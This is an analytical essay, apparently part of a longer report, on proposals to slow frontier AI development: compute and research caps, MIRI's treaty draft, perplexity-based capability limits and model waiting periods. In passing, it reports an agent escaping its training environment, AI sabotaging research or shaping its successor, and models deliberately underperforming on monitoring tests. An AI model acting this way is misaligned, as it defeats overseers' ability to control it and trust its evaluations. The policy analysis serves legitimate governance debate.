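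A one-sided restriction can do harm if it is badly timed, so a late slowdown that suits a single developer may be wrong for a country with a reckless rival. If a monthly risk ceiling slows only the leader, the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the combined chance that any developer causes one rises from 80 to 97 percent. This happens because the ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the less careful follower almost catches up. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, with 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, lowers the combined risk to 41 percent.

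People who call China the worse actor may mean that it would take fewer precautions or that it would use AI to dominate others. Only the first concern affects the chance of losing control, and the seriousness of the second depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Factories, energy, alliances and the ability to put AI to use also contribute to national power. Bauschard questions whether the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh all of these.

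Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI rather than achieve AGI. If so, they would give up less by agreeing to limits on the most capable systems, and a short American slowdown would be less risky. But a government can change its goal, particularly if its rival seems close to a decisive weapon. Chinese companies may also have ambitions that their government doesn't share.

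The case for a short one-sided slowdown therefore depends on the size of the lead, how much the follower copies and whether the leader uses the time for safety research. A longer slowdown needs the other side's cooperation and a way to check it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress. Neither country has to slow down to begin that work. In Gan's example, halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement by almost 13 months.

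## Kinds of restriction and who pays for each

Proposals for slowing AI range from a two-week wait at one company to a worldwide halt that could last decades. They also differ in who bears the loss. A ban on large training runs would mostly affect future users and the companies that make and own chips, whereas a limit on capability research could leave today's customers better off.

### A ceiling on training and research

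MIRI's draft agreement is one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The ban would start well below the compute used to train GPT-4, and at a thousandth of the cap that *Keep the Future Human* proposed. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

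People could keep using the models that existed when the agreement began, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but the public would give up most later improvements. An agreement that began in 2027 would leave people with much better but also more dangerous models than one that began in 2025.

AI researchers would lose the freedom to work on more capable general models. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

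The agreement would also end the American lead in AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede all of this but think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require that researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Outsiders could check the research record, but experts may never agree that a method will work on systems nobody has built.

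Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer an agreement that can last much longer, since leaders could still end it early. But if the institutions that enforce the agreement become powerful, it is doubtful that leaders would be willing to end it.

They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Whether that chance justifies a halt of this length depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose a 20-year halt postpones an immediate doubling of welfare, and the catastrophe would otherwise come in year 20. By the break-even rule, the halt must lower the chance of catastrophe by 41 percentage points at a discount rate of 3 percent, 11 points at 1 percent and 1 point at 0.1 percent. If existing models and specialised systems could deliver nine tenths of the welfare gain on time, the threshold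 at 3 percent would fall to about 4 points. A 10 percent risk would then justify the halt if the halt removed nearly half of that risk.

### Moving compute from research to customers

Developers could also keep all their chips running but change what they use them for. Dean and Larsen propose that from January 2027, companies use at most 15 percent of their compute for capability research. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Work that improves both safety and capability would count as capability research, as would customers' conversations with a model if the company used them for training.

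In their example, which has a slightly looser cap of 20 percent, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that does not improve capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. Customers would have 2.7 times as much computing power, so they could get faster answers, higher usage limits or lower prices. This kind of restriction can therefore raise welfare at first, but it causes a loss later because better models arrive late.

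Developers might gain or lose revenue in the meantime. Suppose they cut prices until customers use all the extra compute. If halving the price quadruples usage, their revenue from customers rises by 64 percent. If halving the price raises usage by only 41 percent, revenue falls by 63 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a company's customers could welcome a cap that its investors oppose.

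A company that chooses to spend 64 percent of its compute on capability research presumably expects to earn more that way than by selling the compute now. Part of that expected return comes from overtaking rivals or not being overtaken. If every company accepts the same cap, each gives up the chance to get ahead but is also less likely to fall behind. An industry-wide cap would therefore reduce a company's profits less than the same cap adopted alone.

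Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, 15 percent of next year's compute equals 60 percent of this year's. After about 13 months, the company would be doing as much capability research as it did before the cap. The cap would set research back once, by about a year, without slowing its growth after that. Lifting the cap suddenly would more than quadruple the compute available for capability research, so lifting it gradually would be safer.

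Dean and Larsen say a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy, such as MIRI's agreement or *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own plan for an international slowdown.

IFP suggests a similar but conditional shift of resources. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff either to wider use of existing AI or to work that makes automated research safer. Nobody would give up anything until a threshold was crossed, but the rule would also provide no extra time before then.

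### Four options for the United States

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways the US government could slow domestic AI development. *AI 2040: Plan A* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks starting with domestic regulation may be better. The group would begin with the simplest measures and move to rules that are better but harder to carry out.

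The simplest restriction is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Customers would have plenty of compute but no better models, and safety researchers would have no compute unless the government exempted them. The group sees the pause as a stopgap.

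The government could instead require that at least 70 percent of compute go to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was really about safety, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share of their compute. A company that used it for capability research would give its results to competitors. Developers would lose some trade secrets, and if a company did find a more powerful method with that compute, rivals abroad could also use it.

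Another option is to let companies automate their research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still sell their newest models, so customers would lose nothing at first, but the companies' researchers would have to use weaker tools. The group adds that this would delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. It recommends using this rule or the compute minimums, but not both.

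The group considered a limit on risk itself the best option in principle. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government could, for instance, require it to stay below a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies with good evidence of safety could continue, and those without it would bear most of the burden. Unlike the other rules, this one would give a company an incentive to choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, because doing so would lower its measured risk.

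Like Gan's monthly ceiling, this limit would still permit a high total risk. If three companies each operated at the limit and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 30 percent in a year. The risk estimates would also be subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

### Limits tied to measured capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made another proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.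 The position of the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The delay to AI's benefits would depend on how quickly developers could produce the safeguards. The limits would delay nothing if the safeguards were ready in time, but the benefits of more capable AI would be lost for good if nobody ever found adequate ones. Altman and Brockman say they would accept that loss rather than surrender human control. They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so nobody can yet estimate the delay. OpenAI has some experience of acting alone. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment.

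OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its ability from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers could base shared safety standards on perplexity. He published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can now see more clearly where the company stands.

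A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute because perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one. If the perplexity limit is fixed, a more efficient algorithm only lets a developer reach it with less compute.

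Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but described several problems with the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. One is that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as its developers want.

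*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

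These are strong arguments against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a model that can evade monitoring might deliberately do badly on the test. The two companies agree that a limit should depend on capability, but they have not agreed on a number to base it on.

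### A waiting period between models

Amodei published the second part of his essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI improves AI, and to pace frontier AI development more generally. It would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

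For the speed limit, Ord suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A regulator could lengthen this period. As with the nine-month rule, companies could sell the new model in the meantime, so the wait would slow their research first. If each improvement had to wait at least 60 days before contributing to the next, there could be only about six rounds of improvement a year. Setting a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time would rule out runaway growth in the strict sense, though each round could still bring a large improvement.

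Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. The table compares the measures with the group's compute cap and a 20-year version of MIRI's halt.

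| Restriction | Estimated delay | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 0.02 |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | about 4 weeks | 0.2 |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | about a year | 2.7 |
| Halt of 20 years | 20 years | 41 |

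*The last column is in percentage points and comes from the break-even rule, for a postponed doubling of welfare, a 3 percent discount rate and a catastrophe in year 20. The delays for waiting periods are median forecasts for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. All figures depend on their assumptions.*

Postponing one training run has little effect because the rest of the research continues. A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. But the estimates assume that the waiting period covers even small improvements, while Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

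The mildest measures need to lower the risk only slightly to be worthwhile, but they may not do even that. Two or three days are unlikely to matter for safety research. Lifland still sees some value in the 14-day period, because companies would learn to slow down this way before they need to do it for longer.

### Whether a year or two is enough

Amodei and Lifland disagree about the length of the delay because they disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small". He wants to slow down without stopping, partly because authoritarian states might otherwise build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build powerful AI safely.

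Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. The AI Futures Project thinks this will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

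The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work will make AI safe. Confident claims that making AI safe will take decades could be criticized for the same reason. Both sides are forecasting the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

However, the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that governments could use a year's delay to develop ways of verifying a longer agreement. Its author guesses that aggressive restrictions on training could gain at least a year, because developers would need about that long to find algorithms that work around them. If the restrictions also took a year to introduce, governments would have two years in total to work on verification. The author expects this plan to fail if it starts during an intelligence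 explosion, when AI could find the new algorithms much faster.

Many supporters of pacing want much looser limits than the AI Futures Project does. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July open letter, as saying that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "much faster than even today's rate". This would mean giving up a sudden acceleration that hasn't happened yet. People would lose little at first, and would probably notice what they had missed only by comparing their lives with a forecast.

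### Whether restrictions protect the leading companies

Critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown would benefit from it. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after the second essay. This is weak evidence, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the measures to be expensive.

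Amodei says that people have accused his company of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that serve its own interests, and he cites its record of safety work and support for regulation as evidence of its aims. The newsletter writer Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, also rejects the charge and thinks Amodei feels a genuine obligation to warn people. But a company can be sincere about the danger and still profit from a rule, because the rule's effect on competition depends on its design rather than on the company's motives.

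A percentage cap largely preserves an established company's lead. Suppose an established company has 100 units of compute and spends 64 on capability research, while a newcomer with 10 units tries to catch up by spending 9. The established company does about seven times as much research. If both may spend only 15 percent of their compute on research, the established company does ten times as much. A rule that 70 percent of compute must go to customers would be worse for the newcomer, which might have no customers yet. Exempting small developers would help them until they outgrew the exemption.

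A fixed ceiling has the opposite effect. MIRI's limit would stop the largest companies from training their next models but would hardly affect developers that could never afford such large training runs. Limits on measured capability would also stop the leaders first, and others could catch up until everyone reached the same limit. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position should prefer a percentage cap to either limit. Expensive requirements such as audits and embedded evaluators would also favour large companies, because they can spread the costs over more sales.

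Amodei wants outsiders to enforce the rules, which answers part of the objection. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These conditions would make it harder for companies to use a weak federal law to avoid stricter state rules or liability, but the law could still burden small developers more than large ones.

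### The loss of useful inventions

The larger loss may fall on people who have no part in the dispute. IFP warns that slowing AI could mean slower economic growth, fewer new technologies and later cures for diseases. Amodei, who supports a slowdown, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. That is less than 0.1 percent of the world's population, so a delay that lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more lives on average than it lost, even counting only people now alive. A delay that did not improve safety would still lead to the 6 million deaths. The one-tenth figure is invented, and the comparison counts only deaths.

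Exemptions and the use of existing AI can reduce this loss. MIRI's agreement would allow specialised systems, which could include medical ones, and a cap on capability research would give hospitals and laboratories more access to current models. These measures would help less if the most useful discoveries need more capable general models, as Amodei's forecast suggests some will.

### What the law allows so far

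American rules have used compute thresholds mostly to decide which companies must provide information. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, an executive order by President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until it was rescinded. California's AI safety law uses compute and revenue thresholds to decide which companies must meet transparency requirements. Neither rule set a maximum amount of compute. The report also warns that such thresholds may become less useful as models improve by using more compute to answer questions, which does not count as training.

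The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down with little preparation. That may be true technically, but a reader of the project's August post objected that no law authorised it. Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and the reader said no statute explicitly mentioned compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. Congress could pass one that did, but the reader doubted it would act in time.

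MIRI's agreement is harder to put in place because it needs at least the United States and China to join, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, is voluntary. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and postponed training run are also voluntary, and the company can abandon either if a competitor gets too close.
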